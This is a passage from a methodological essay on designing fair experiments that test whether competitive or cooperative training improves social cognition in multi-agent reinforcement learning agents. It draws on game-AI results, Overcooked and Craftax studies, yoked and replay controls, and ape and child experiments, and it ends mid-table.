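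A comparison that trains one cooperative pair and one zero-sum pair is therefore hard to interpret. If both pairs reach a point where V is zero, the experiment may show no difference even if competition improves social cognition in richer settings. If the cooperative pair settles on a convention early while the zero-sum pair keeps cycling, the zero-sum learner may do better on a test of social cognition only because its partner kept changing, and a cooperative learner with a changeable partner might have done just as well.

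### Strong players that ignore their opponents

Larger games leave more to discover than penny matching, but an agent can still play them well without modelling its opponent. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess, in which each player sees only part of the board. Obscuro is stronger than the world's top-ranked human, and scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the best earlier program. It aims for play close to equilibrium and does not try to model its opponent.

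Playing as if every opponent were perfect can lose Obscuro games against weak players. In one endgame where it was slightly behind, it gave up a rook for a 50% chance of winning immediately. That is probably the best move against a perfect opponent. Against a weak one, a quieter move would probably have won more often, but a player would need to have judged its opponent's strength to know to choose it.

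Obscuro reasons about others in one sense. It keeps a list of all the positions consistent with what it has seen and considers which of them the opponent might believe possible, so it can bluff. But this reasoning applies to any competent opponent, and the programmers built it in. An agent could in principle acquire the same skill through zero-sum training and still have no reason to learn about its particular opponent. Tests of social cognition need to distinguish reasoning about competent opponents in general from learning about a particular one.

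The strongest poker programs also play a fixed strategy, according to *StratFormer* (2026), which presents an agent that does adapt to its opponents. Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, tested such adaptation in a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a very small poker game. Their opponent-modelling program earned significantly more than exact equilibrium strategies did. V was evidently positive against that mixed set of opponents, which training only against near-perfect players would have hidden.

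### Partners the learner can direct

The kitchen experiment by Mon-Williams and colleagues shows which features of a cooperative task make an agent model its partner. The partners' speeds at preparing ingredients and at serving soup varied independently. A fast partner could act at almost every step, while a slow one waited up to nine steps between actions. The learner was fairly fast at both jobs and had one extra action, which assigned the partner's job.

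The researchers compared recurrent networks from three training conditions.

| Partners in training | Could the learner set the partner's job? | Information about the partner's speeds in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Yes | Most |
| One | Yes | Less |
| Many | No | Least |

They recorded each network's internal activity over 20 episodes with each of 46 partners in each of five kitchen layouts, then trained probes to recover the partner's speeds from that activity. Surprisingly, networks that had trained with many partners but could not direct them (last row) carried less information about speed than networks that had trained with only one.

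The formula for V suggests that this is because knowing that a partner serves slowly is much more valuable when the learner can move it to another job. But directing the partner also makes it easier to study, since the learner can try it at each job and watch the result. The researchers partly allowed for this by switching the partner's job halfway through when the learner could not do so, but the experiment does not fully separate the effect of having a use for the information from the effect of having better access to it.

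Another experiment suggests that direct control is not essential. The partner only prepared ingredients, and some partners acted at random much more often than others. The learner could see its own square and what it was holding, but not its partner. It could still adjust how much of the work it did itself. With unfamiliar partners, learners with memory delivered 9.43 soups per episode if they had trained with many partners and 5.8 if they had trained with one. Learners without memory delivered 1.08.

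Networks could also revise their estimates. In a version where the partner sometimes changed partway through an episode, the researchers replaced partners fast at one job with partners fast at the other. Soup production fell, then recovered as the learner gave the new partner a different job.

The learner's own speed also mattered. When it was faster than the speed the researchers chose, it learned a policy that did not depend on its partner, presumably because it could do most of the work alone. When it was slower, it had trouble learning the task. A stronger agent can therefore have less reason to model others. This is a problem for any experiment in which one reward structure makes learning easier than the other.

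Partner modelling therefore does not require competition, but the study had no competitive condition to test whether competition would add to it. To avoid failed training runs, the researchers trained five networks per layout and kept the one that earned the most reward, so the thousands of test episodes come from only a handful of selected networks. These episodes don't show how often new training runs would produce the same ranking.

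### A mixed pool of opponents

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found a way to keep information about partners useful while the partners learn. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. Each player earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 and the other lost 1.

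Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against an agent with a fixed rule. The rule consisted of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agents got no label for their opponent's type, so they had to infer it from the moves. They ended up cooperating with one another.

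Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the setup at a time. In one version, the learning agents were told at the start of each game either the opponent's rule or that the opponent was another learning agent. In the other, they never played against fixed-rule agents. Both versions ended in mutual defection. The researchers ran each experiment ten times from different random starts, and the main result held for two learning algorithms.

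Their explanation has three steps:

- An agent that meets many fixed rules learns to recognise the current one and adapt to it within the game. In separate tests, agents trained only against fixed rules quickly found the best response to each opponent.
- An opponent can exploit this adaptability. A new agent that trained against a frozen adaptive agent learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
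- When two agents with this skill meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and both learn to cooperate more.

The last step was less reliable for one of the algorithms, whose agents sometimes fell back into mutual defection.

The mixed pool is useful for comparing reward structures because the fixed-rule agents never settle on a convention or drift towards random play. Half of each agent's games still involve an unfamiliar partner, no matter how the learning agents behave towards one another. The version with labels also shows that an agent may not learn to infer what it already knows. The agents in that version had more information about their opponents but didn't need to infer anything about them.

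The study covers only a mixed-motive game, and its design can't be used unchanged in the other conditions. We can see why by splitting the payoffs into a common part and a conflict part, as in the previous section. Suppose half the partners play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the learner's last move, and the other half always defect. Over a long game, the learner's average scores per round are as follows.

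| Version of the game | Best policy with tit-for-tat | Best policy with a defector | Informed score | Uninformed score | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperate (1) | Cooperate (0.5) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Original, mixed-motive | Cooperate (1) | Defect (0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Zero-sum | Any (0) | Defect (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here, the uninformed score is the best that a learner can do if it ignores its partner's moves. In the cooperative version, cooperating always helps the team. In the zero-sum version, defecting is at least as good as any alternative against either partner. Only in the original game does the learner need to know which partner it faces. An experiment with these partners would probably find that mixed-motive learners were best at modelling others, which would appear to confirm the mixed-motive hypothesis. But the result would follow from the choice of partners,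 and partners with other fixed rules could favour learners from a different version of the game.

### Requirements for a fair task

The partner's relevant trait should be hidden so that the learner can discover it only by watching the partner over time, which requires memory. Many standard tasks do not reward memory. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined 37 cooperative scenarios and found that memory improved the reward in only 16. It brought no reliable gain in any of the 16 Overcooked layouts, although it helped a great deal in the kitchen experiment above, where the partners varied and the learner could direct them. Changing the partners and the available actions may therefore make memory useful in a game where it otherwise is not.

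Experimenters can easily reuse their test by training networks with and without memory from the same random starts and checking whether memory reliably brings more reward. Checking only that past events influence an agent's actions isn't enough, because Tessera and colleagues found such influence in all 37 scenarios. Memory may also help an agent keep track of the environment rather than its partner. Repeating the test with one constant partner would reveal this, since any advantage that remains can't come from telling partners apart.

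The partners should call for different responses, but a larger pool isn't always better. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) used a signalling game in which one player saw a number from 1 to 4 and sent one of four signals, and the other had to guess the number. Each pair that trained together invented its own code, so a new receiver had to work out its partner's code over 16 rounds. It gained a point for each correct guess, lost one for each wrong guess and scored nothing if it declined to guess. As the pool of training partners grew, a single network adapted less well and settled on one general policy for all of them. An experimenter should check in pilot runs that learners under both reward structures can adapt to the partners in the pool.

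The learner should also be able to influence its partner, and this influence has to be as useful for harming as for helping. Suppose the learner assigns its partner one of three jobs. A cooperative learner earns the partner's output, and a zero-sum learner loses the same amount. Partners differ in which job suits them, and every arrangement of aptitudes across the jobs is equally likely. Frozen partners can follow even a rival's assignments, because they never learn to resist.

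| Partner's output at its best, middle and worst job | V for a cooperative learner | V for a zero-sum learner |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 2 | 8 − 4 = 4 | −2 − (−4) = 2 |
| 8, 5, 2 | 8 − 5 = 3 | −2 − (−5) = 3 |

If the three jobs have outputs of 8, 2 and 2, a cooperative learner has to find the one good job, while a zero-sum learner can choose either of the two bad ones and would often do so by luck. Cooperative learners would therefore have twice as much to gain from knowing their partners. Raising one of the 2s to 5 makes the potential gains equal, and also makes the best and worst jobs equally hard to find.

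In a small game, an experimenter can calculate V exactly. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* finds best responses by trying every possible sequence of moves. In a larger game, the experimenter can estimate V before the main experiment by training two networks with the same frozen partners. One network receives the partner's type as an input, and the other has neither the type nor any memory. The difference between their scores estimates V, though it will be too low if the informed network doesn't fully use the type. The estimates for the two conditions should use rewards rescaled as in the previous section, since doubling every reward also doubles V.

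A third network, with memory but no label, shows how much of V a learner can recover by watching. This share should also be similar in both conditions, since information about a partner is useless if the episode ends before the learner can discover it. If V or the share differs between conditions, the experimenter should adjust the partners or the game and measure again before the main training runs. If the partners learn too, V can change during training, so the experimenter should save frozen copies of them at intervals and repeat the measurement with those copies.

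## Separating the incentive to compete from the experience it brings

Changing the payoff changes much more than the learner's goal. Suppose that two agents gather food in the same field, and that an experimenter replaces their shared reward with a zero-sum one. This could affect the learner's social cognition in at least four ways:

- The learner now gains when its partner does badly, so it has different uses for what it knows about the partner.
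- If the partner is learning too, it may start to hide food, bluff or block the learner's path.
- The agents may keep away from each other, which gives the learner less chance to watch its partner.
- The learner may become better or worse at gathering food, and skilled agents reach stages of the game that unskilled agents never see.

### Total, incentive and experience effects

The total effect of competition is the difference in social cognition between zero-sum and cooperative learners when both their rewards and the experience those rewards produce can differ. The incentive effect is the difference caused by the learner's own reward while its partners' behaviour stays fixed. The experience effect is the difference caused by the partners and situations that a reward structure produces.

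In Humphrey's ratchet, social skill grows because rivals keep getting harder to outwit. This escalation is part of the total effect, so an experimenter testing the ratchet should leave it in. If the experimenter freezes the partners and finds no difference, the ratchet may still work.

Measuring the incentive effect tests the narrower claim that an agent trying to beat others learns to model them better than an agent trying to help them, even if the others behave identically. A developer deciding whether to train agents by self-play mostly needs to know the total effect. One who wants socially skilled agents without rewarding them for beating others also needs to know the incentive effect. If it is small, cooperative agents might learn most of the skill from partners that were trained competitively.

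Some evidence suggests that partners can affect what an agent learns even when its own reward stays the same. Liebana, Lozano Iglesias and colleagues gave agents individualistic, competitive or cooperative rewards in simulations inspired by the game Overcooked (*Emergent Collective Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Attitudes*). In preliminary results, agents with the same reward could learn different policies depending on the other agents' rewards. Similarly, Weis and colleagues found that agents that had learned to exploit a frozen partner moved towards cooperation once they trained with each other.

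*From static to adaptive*, published in a journal for high-school researchers, kept the reward zero-sum and varied whether the opponents kept learning. Teams of two simulated spacecraft fought over a landing pad. A team whose opponents learned alongside it developed more distinct tactics, such as baiting, than a team whose opponents had stopped learning after basic training. But the study compared only one team from each kind of training. The frozen opponents also stayed at a basic level, so the difference in tactics could be due to stronger opponents rather than adaptive ones.

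### What changed in Multi-Agent Craftax

*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) compares cooperation and competition in Multi-Agent Craftax, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Agents gather materials, make tools, find food and water, and fight off zombies. An agent earns 1 point the first time in an episode that it completes each of 22 achievements, such as placing a table or collecting coal. It also earns 0.1 points for each unit of health it gains and loses 0.1 for each unit it loses.

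The researchers trained groups of four agents for 100 million steps, with a separate learning process for each agent. In the baseline, each agent earned its own reward. In the cooperative condition, all four earned a shared reward. In the competitive condition, agents could attack one another, earning 1 point for an attack and losing 0.5 for being attacked.

Achievements fell below the baseline in both conditions. Cooperative agents spent more of their time within view of one another, and competitive agents spent less. Ye and colleagues conclude that competition lowered performance in this game rather than producing more complex behaviour. They attribute the poor cooperative results to the shared reward, which made it harder for agents to tell which actions had earned it.

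The comparison cannot isolate the effect of conflict, partly because the competitive condition was not zero-sum. An attack also gave the attacker 0.5 units of health and cost the victim 1 unit, so the attacker gained 1.05 points in all and the victim lost 0.6. Two agents that attacked each other would each gain a net 0.45 points per exchange, for as long as their health lasted. Agents could attack repeatedly, and each attack was worth as much as a new achievement. Competitive agents may have completed fewer achievements simply because they had another way to score.

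Sharing the reward causes a different problem, which is noise. If four agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, each agent's own reward accounts for only a quarter of the variance in their total, and the rest is noise to that agent. The total also has twice the standard deviation of a single agent's reward, which can affect learning, as the section on payoffs explains.

The conditions may also have differed in how much agents could learn from 100 million steps. The researchers did not fix the length of episodes in this comparison. Each episode continued until all four agents had died, and dead agents could do nothing until it ended. If attacks killed some agents early, those agents spent more of their training steps dead.

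The competitive condition changed the rules as well as the reward, because baseline agents could not attack one another. A cleaner design would allow attacks in every condition and change only how they affect the reward. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) presents games in which an experimenter can switch between private, partly shared and fully shared rewards without changing the rules, but none of these options makes a mixed-motive game zero-sum.

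Achievements and proximity don't measure social cognition, so even without these problems the results would provide little evidence about it. An agent that keeps its distance has fewer chances to study its rivals, but it may also be good at predicting where they will go. The researchers tried rewarding agents for staying within view of one another. The agents did so, but got less reward from the game itself. Such a bonus could equalise exposure between conditions, but it adds another incentive. A small map, or a game in which the agents must meet every round, would avoid this.

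### A shared pool of frozen partners

The simplest way to estimate the incentive effect is to train cooperative and zero-sum learners with the same pool of frozen partners, with each partner drawn equally often in both conditions. The partners then can't become more cunning in one condition than in the other, so any difference must start with the learner's reward.

The learners' experience may still differ because they choose their own actions. A zero-sum learner may run away from partners that a cooperative learner would follow. The incentive effect, as defined here, includes these differences in experience.

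The result also depends on how the partners in the pool were trained. Partners from cooperative training may be helpful and easy to predict, while partners from zero-sum training may bluff. As the previous section showed, the choice of pool can also make information about partners more valuable under one reward than the other. An experimenter therefore needs partners from both kinds of training.

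### Yoked partners

Animal researchers use yoked controls to give two subjects the same experience when only one of them can influence it. In *Assessing African grey parrots' prosocial tendencies in a token choice paradigm*, two parrots took turns choosing tokens that brought rewards. In the yoked control, instead of letting the second bird choose, the experimenter repeated its choices from the previous session. The first bird received as many rewards as before, but no longer because of its partner's decisions. If the first bird behaved differently, it was probably responding to its partner and not just to the rewards.

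For learning agents, an experimenter can train a cooperative pair and save a copy of the partner every million steps. A new learner with a zero-sum reward then trains with these copies in the same order, from beginner to expert. Unlike the parrot's replayed choices, a saved policy can still respond to the new learner's actions within an episode, but it doesn't learn from those actions.

Unlike a fixed pool, this control reproduces how partners changed during training, but those changes were responses to a different learner. In zero-sum penny matching, a partner may have switched from heads to tails because the original learner had started to predict heads. For a new learner with different habits, the timing of the switch is arbitrary. In the cooperative game, the saved partner has probably settled on one side of the coin, and a new learner can adopt the same convention. Yoking therefore removes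 more from zero-sum training than from cooperative training.

The new learner may also progress at a different speed and so meet partners that are too strong or too weak for it. Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Do it yourself*, tackled a similar problem with 95 children aged 5 to 7, who were learning what determines how much water an object displaces. Some children predicted the results of experiments, while others saw the predictions of a fictitious child. The researchers matched these predictions to the child watching by computing them with a statistical model that started from similar beliefs. The predictions agreed with an ideal model of the individual child 94.6% of the time on average. The children who made their own predictions were still somewhat better at applying what they had learned to new tasks, scoring 75% against 67%.

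An experimenter could similarly adjust the partners to the learner's skill by moving on to the next saved copy only when the learner reaches a set score. But a slow learner would then spend longer with weak partners, so the two groups' experience would no longer match. A fixed schedule makes sense for the main comparison, and the experimenter can then check whether the result holds with an adjustable one.

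Yoking can also have lasting effects of its own. *Metaplasticity and behavior* describes yoked rats that received shocks at the same times as other rats, but only the other rats could control the shocks. When the yoked rats later had control, they failed to learn how to use it, whereas the rats that had been in control learned faster than rats with no previous shocks. A yoked learner might similarly do badly on a test of social cognition because its training partners never adapted to it.

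The remedy is to yoke every group, so that all the learners train with partners that adapted to someone else. Besides training zero-sum learners with partners from cooperative runs, the experimenter should train other zero-sum learners with partners saved from earlier zero-sum runs, and do the same for cooperative learners.

Yoking sometimes changes a learner's experience too little to serve as a useful control. In studies of teaching software that adapts its help to each student, a yoked student receives the help that the software chose for another student. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* points out that this help may suit the yoked student by coincidence. Likewise, if every cooperative run ends in the same convention, a partner saved from one run will suit a learner in another, and the experiment can't show whether live adaptation matters.

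### Replayed experience

In a stricter control, the experimenter records everything that happens in a training run and trains two new learners on the same recording, using the recorded rewards to compute C for one and D for the other. Both learners receive the same observations, actions and partner behaviour, and neither can seek out different situations. However, networks often learn badly from another agent's experience.

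In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) paired an active network that played Atari games with a passive one that learned from the active network's play. The two had the same design and trained on the same data in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that was enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of situations on average.

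The main reason is that a recording contains little information about actions the active network rarely took. If the passive network overestimates one of these actions, it can't correct the error by trying the action. Ostrovski and colleagues also copied a trained network, froze the original, and trained the copy on the original's play. The copy started out as good as the original, but its performance fell rapidly in all except the easiest games.

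The problem also affects agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested such agents on 31 tasks, mostly simulated robotics. Agents that learned from recordings of other agents' experience usually did worse than the agents that made the recordings, even with the same number of training steps.

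This would be particularly unfair when comparing rewards. A recording of cooperative play contains few attempts to harm the partner, so a learner that earns D would have little evidence about its best moves. Recordings of zero-sum play would put cooperative learners at the same disadvantage.

One partial solution is to record agents that explore widely. Chen and colleagues found that recordings from a novelty-seeking agent greatly reduced the disadvantage of passive learning, although on two hard tasks every agent trained on such data did much worse than one trained on ordinary play. The other is to let each learner collect some of its own experience. In the Atari study, 10–20% of such data substantially reduced the gap between active and passive networks, and 50% closed it. Chen and colleagues found that about 10% was often enough. But the experience learners collect depends on their rewards,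 so experience no longer matches exactly across conditions.

### A learner without partners

A solo learner shows how much of a test score comes from skills that don't involve other agents, such as finding food or remembering a map. If zero-sum and cooperative learners score no better than solo learners, either they have learned nothing about others or the test doesn't measure what they learned.

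Partners also change the environment an agent learns in. When agents in Multi-Agent Craftax used a crafting table, it was their own less than 10% of the time, compared with 25% if they had picked at random among four agents' tables. An agent playing alone has to build every table it uses. It has also never seen another agent, so it may fail a social test just because the test looks unfamiliar.

Ye and colleagues used a better baseline in another experiment. They trained a new agent alongside experts that were either visible or invisible to it. Invisible experts still gathered materials and left tools behind, so the new agent lost only the chance to watch them. It averaged 14.4 achievements with visible experts and 15.4 with invisible ones, so watching them did not raise its score. In a test of social cognition, a learner trained with invisible partners would find visible agents unfamiliar.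 The experimenter should therefore give it a short period of practice with visible partners before the test, and give the other learners the same practice.

### An invented example

Yoked partners let an experimenter vary the learner's reward and the partners' training separately. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) explains the general idea of splitting a treatment into parts that a randomised trial can assign independently. For example, a trial could separate the effect of nicotine from the other effects of smoking by giving some smokers cigarettes without nicotine.

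Suppose that learners then take a test of social cognition, scored from 0 to 100, with these average results. The numbers are invented.

| Learner's reward | Partners saved from cooperative runs | Partners saved from zero-sum runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 60 | 72 |
| Zero-sum | 62 | 75 |

Learners with both a zero-sum reward and partners from zero-sum runs scored 75, which is 15 points more than fully cooperative learners. Starting from the fully cooperative group, this difference splits as follows:

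- Incentive effect: 62 − 60 = 2
- Experience effect: 72 − 60 = 12
- Interaction: 75 − 62 − 72 + 60 = 1

The interaction is the effect of making both changes together minus the sum of their separate effects. Because of it, the incentive effect depends on the partners. It is 2 points with partners from cooperative runs and 3 with partners from zero-sum runs, or 2.5 on average. The average experience effect is 12.5, and the two averages add up to 15.

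These results would suggest that competition improves social cognition mainly by producing partners that are worth studying. A cooperative learner would get most of the benefit by training with such partners. If the scores of 62 and 72 had both been 60, all 15 points would come from the interaction between reward and partners. Neither would have any effect alone, so it would be meaningless to ask which one was responsible.

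The 15 points leave out the effect of partners adapting to the learner, because none of these partners did. Measuring the total effect also requires ordinary co-learning pairs. If these pairs scored 61 in the cooperative condition and 80 in the zero-sum condition, the total effect would be 19 points. The other 4 points would come from live adaptation, which would have added 1 point to the cooperative score and 5 to the zero-sum score. Comparing these two gains is the closest the design comes to isolating the arms race.

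Each learner should receive partners from a different saved run. If all learners in the right-hand column trained with partners from a single zero-sum run, the 12-point experience effect might be due to a peculiarity of that run. Drawing partners at random from many runs gives what *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) calls interventional effects, in which subjects experience conditions drawn at random from those that the other treatment produces.

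One could instead ask how a particular learner would have done with the partners it would have met under the other reward. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) notes that experiments can't measure such effects, since nobody can undergo both treatments from the same starting point. A network can, because the experimenter can train it in the cooperative condition, save its partners, return it to its starting weights, and train it again with those partners and a zero-sum reward. This makes the comparison more precise, but the partners will still have adapted to how the network behaved under the cooperative reward.

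Detecting small effects takes many runs, which a later section covers. If each of the four averages in the table had an independent standard error of 2 points, the average incentive effect would be 2.5 ± 2 points and the interaction 1 ± 4 points. Such an experiment would clearly detect the experience effect but could not establish whether the other two effects exist.

### What an equal budget means

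Two conditions can match in number of environment steps, the usual measure of training budget, and still give agents different amounts of useful experience. In Multi-Agent Craftax, an agent that died halfway through every episode would spend only 50 million of its 100 million steps learning to play. Agents that avoid one another also have fewer steps in which to observe others. The experimenter should therefore fix the length of episodes, keep every agent active throughout, and record how often the learner can see its partner.

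The number of updates, meaning adjustments to the network, should also be equal. Some algorithms use each step of experience once or a few times, while others store it and learn from it repeatedly. Ostrovski and colleagues found that more updates made passive networks worse. In a comparison between yoked and co-learning partners, only the learner's own updates need to match, because training a live partner takes extra computation but doesn't give the learner any extra practice.

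Tuning, the search for settings such as the size of each update, can also bias the comparison. Ye and colleagues mostly used the default settings of a public code library. Even when every condition uses the same settings, those settings may suit one kind of reward better than another. The experimenter should try the same number of settings in each condition and choose those that earn the most reward in the game, without looking at the social-cognition scores.

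The main runs should then start from scratch with the chosen settings. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 settings in one condition and 5 in the other, and reports the best score from each. If all the settings are equally good and scores differ only by normally distributed luck, the best of 20 will still beat the best of 5 by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. New runs remove this advantage, although the condition where more settings were tried may still have better settings.

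### Why equal skill can mislead

If cooperative learners become better at the game, comparing only runs that reached the same final skill can make the conditions appear to differ in social cognition when they don't. In another invented example, half the runs in each condition get a lucky random start, which adds 10 points to both their game skill and their social-cognition score. Cooperative training also adds 10 points to game skill but has no effect on social cognition.

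| Condition | Start | Game skill | Social cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Unlucky | 60 | 50 |
| Cooperative | Lucky | 70 | 60 |
| Zero-sum | Unlucky | 50 | 50 |
| Zero-sum | Lucky | 60 | 60 |

On average, both conditions score 55 for social cognition. But an experimenter who keeps only the runs with a game skill of 60 is comparing unlucky cooperative runs with lucky zero-sum runs. Zero-sum training then appears to improve social cognition by 10 points.

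Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that selecting or adjusting data using something the treatment may have changed can bias a result in any direction and by any amount. They found this practice in 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals. The same risk arises when researchers adjust for final skill in a statistical model, discard runs that failed to learn, or compare an early copy of a fast learner with a late copy of a slow one.

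Experimenters also have no reason to remove differences in skill when measuring the total effect of competition, since competition may act partly through skill. They should report the total effect as a separate result.

An experimenter who wants learners of equal skill should match them before the conditions diverge. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) examines how measuring people before a treatment may change how they respond to it. Networks don't have this problem, because the experimenter can test a copy and leave the original untouched.

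All learners could begin with the same basic training. The experimenter would then make two copies of each learner and train one with a cooperative reward and the other with a zero-sum reward. Because the copies start with identical skill, any later difference between them is due to the condition or to chance. The basic training should be short, because it may establish habits that later training cannot easily change, which would make the two conditions look more alike than they are.

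## Testing social cognition without favouring either condition

Suppose an experimenter trains some learners with shared rewards and others with zero-sum rewards, then tests them all by having them take food without a rival noticing. The zero-sum learners will probably do better, if only because they have always worked against their partners. A test in which the learner leads a partner to food would favour the cooperative learners, because it resembles their training. Experiments with apes and children show that the context of a test can change scores greatly, even when the subjects have similar histories.

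### Apes and children in both contexts

Hare and Tomasello (2004), in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, ran four experiments using two tasks, each with a cooperative and a competitive version. In one task, chimpanzees had to find food hidden in one of two containers. They did no better than chance when a helpful human pointed to the right container, but the same chimpanzees knew where the food was when a competing human tried and failed to reach it. In the other task, they had to discriminate between locations, with no communication involved. They still did better when competing, so part of the advantage may have come from greater effort or attention.

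An ape can work out from a human's reach that the human wants what is in the container, but pointing helps only an ape that expects a human to share information about food. Herrmann and Tomasello (2006), in *Apes’ and children’s understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, had the human communicate in both the cooperative and competitive conditions. A helpful experimenter pointed to the right container and said "Look here", while a competitive one held out her palm towards it and said "No, don't take this one". Ten chimpanzees and two bonobos found the food 56% of the time after the pointing and 69% after the prohibition, where chance was 50%.

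A group of 24 two-year-olds did better with the pointing. Some were afraid to open the forbidden box, or opened it and refused to take the toy, so their low scores may reflect obedience rather than a failure to infer where the toy was.

When later studies made the two versions more alike, the apes did better in the cooperative one, reversing the earlier result. MacLean and Hare (2015), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*, tested 20 chimpanzees and 20 bonobos with a single gesture. A human held out a hand about 5 cm from one of two visible pieces of banana. In the cooperative version, given to half the apes, this was the piece they could have. In the competitive version, given to the other half, it was the piece they could not have. The apes chose correctly 69% of the time in the cooperative version and 42% in the competitive one.

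*Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions* (Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues, 2017) used a transparent box with four towers, each holding two rewards. The subject chose a tower, then a partner tried to choose the same one, but a barrier hid two of the towers from the partner. In the cooperative version, each player got one reward if the choices matched, so the subject's best choice was a tower the partner could see. In the competitive version, the partner took both rewards if the choices matched and the subject took both if they didn't, so the subject's best choice was a tower behind the barrier.

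Twelve apes, six in each version, chose correctly 71% of the time when cooperating and 52% when competing, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Forty-eight four-year-olds, tested with a puppet as the partner, instead scored 53% when cooperating and 71% when competing, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

*A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults* (Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues, 2021) tested 120 four-year-olds with a deception game. The child hid a sticker under one of two cups, and an experimenter asked where it was and always picked the cup the child pointed to. If she picked the empty cup, the child kept the sticker in the competitive version, and the child and the experimenter each got one in the cooperative version. Pointing to the empty cup therefore won in both versions. The younger four-year-olds won more stickers when cooperating, and the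 older ones did about equally well in both versions.

Adults who played online also did better when cooperating. Among 194 people who each played one version, the scores were 71% when cooperating and 51% when competing. Among 174 who played both, they were 81% and 66%. Tsoi and colleagues give the effect sizes as 0.72 and 0.54 standard deviations, respectively.

Yet *Developmental evidence for enhanced theory of mind for competitive versus cooperative contexts* reports the opposite result in two studies of preschool children. The children were better in competitive contexts both at understanding false beliefs and at applying that understanding.

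| Study | Subjects | Cooperative test | Competitive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrmann and Tomasello | 12 apes | 56% | 69% |
| MacLean and Hare | 40 apes | 69% | 42% |
| Grueneisen and colleagues | 12 apes | 71% | 52% |
| Grueneisen and colleagues | 48 children | 53% | 71% |
| Tsoi and colleagues | 194 adults | 71% | 51% |
| Tsoi and colleagues | 174 adults | 81% | 66% |

### Habits that raise one score and lower the other

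Some of these differences may have little to do with understanding. MacLean and Hare filmed the apes and found that, in both versions, they looked first at the banana near the hand about 90% of the time. An ape that tends to take whatever it looks at first will do well in the cooperative version and badly in the competitive one without understanding either. If it takes the indicated piece 65% of the time in both versions, it will score 65% and 35%.

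A better measure is how much the subject changes its behaviour between contexts. MacLean and Hare's apes took the indicated piece 69% of the time when the human was helpful and 58% when the human was competing, a difference of 11 percentage points. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Chimpanzees strategically manipulate what others can see* and found that chimpanzees kept more food covered when they expected a competitor than when they expected a cooperator.

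The same calculation gives a different result for the tower experiment. The apes chose a visible tower 71% of the time when cooperating and 48% when competing, an adjustment of 23 percentage points. For the children, the figures were 53% and 29%, an adjustment of 24 points. Apes and children therefore responded to the context about equally, but the apes chose visible towers more often overall, 59% of the time compared with 41% for the children.

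Neither group had a clear preference in a separate test with a passive partner, so the preference seen in the games seems to have come from something about the games themselves. Grueneisen and colleagues suggest that the children may have found hiding more exciting. The apes' figure is also less certain than it looks, because the average adjustment over both rounds was only 12 points once each ape had also done the other version.

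The payoffs in the tower experiment were also unequal. If the subject chose a tower hidden behind the barrier, the partner had to guess between two towers and matched the subject's choice about half the time. A cooperating subject could therefore expect a reward of 1 from a visible tower and 0.5 from a hidden one, while a competing subject could expect 0 from a visible tower and 1 from a hidden one. Choosing correctly was worth twice as much in the competitive version, so the value of partner information can differ between tests as it can between training conditions.

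The sticker game has a different flaw. Adults in the competitive version switched more often between right and wrong answers. This would be sensible against an opponent that learns from being tricked, but the simulated opponent believed every answer, so the game penalised people who expected a cleverer one. A player who points at random wins half the time, close to the 51% in the first adult sample. In the cooperative version, pointing to the empty cup might not be deceptive, because a partner who knows the rules could take it as advice about which cup to pick.

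### Using an ability and acquiring it

The researchers in these studies varied the context of the test, not the experience that had produced the ability. The apes that took a cooperative test had not grown up in a more cooperative group than the others. If they scored higher, that is evidence about when apes use what they know about others, but not about whether they learned it through competition or cooperation.

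A subject can know something without acting on it. After the tower game, Grueneisen and colleagues asked the children whether it had been easier to win marbles behind the barrier or where there was none. The children who had cooperated answered more accurately than those who had competed, even though they had made worse choices in the game. An experimenter who looked only at the choices would have concluded that competition improved the children's understanding, which is the opposite of what the answers alone would suggest.

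MacLean and Hare came closest to testing the effect of experience. About a week after their first experiment, they gave all 40 apes a cooperative test in which a human pointed to hidden food. In the first ten trials, apes that had met the human as a helper scored 79%, and those that had met the human as a competitor scored 65%. In the next ten trials, the groups no longer differed significantly. The earlier experience seems to have changed what the apes expected of this human, and a little practice was enough to correct it. A learning agent tested just after training might similarly do badly because it still expects its partner to behave as it did in training.

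### Crossing training with test

The remedy is to test every learner in both contexts. Here is an invented example, with scores out of 100.

| Learners | Cooperative test | Competitive test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
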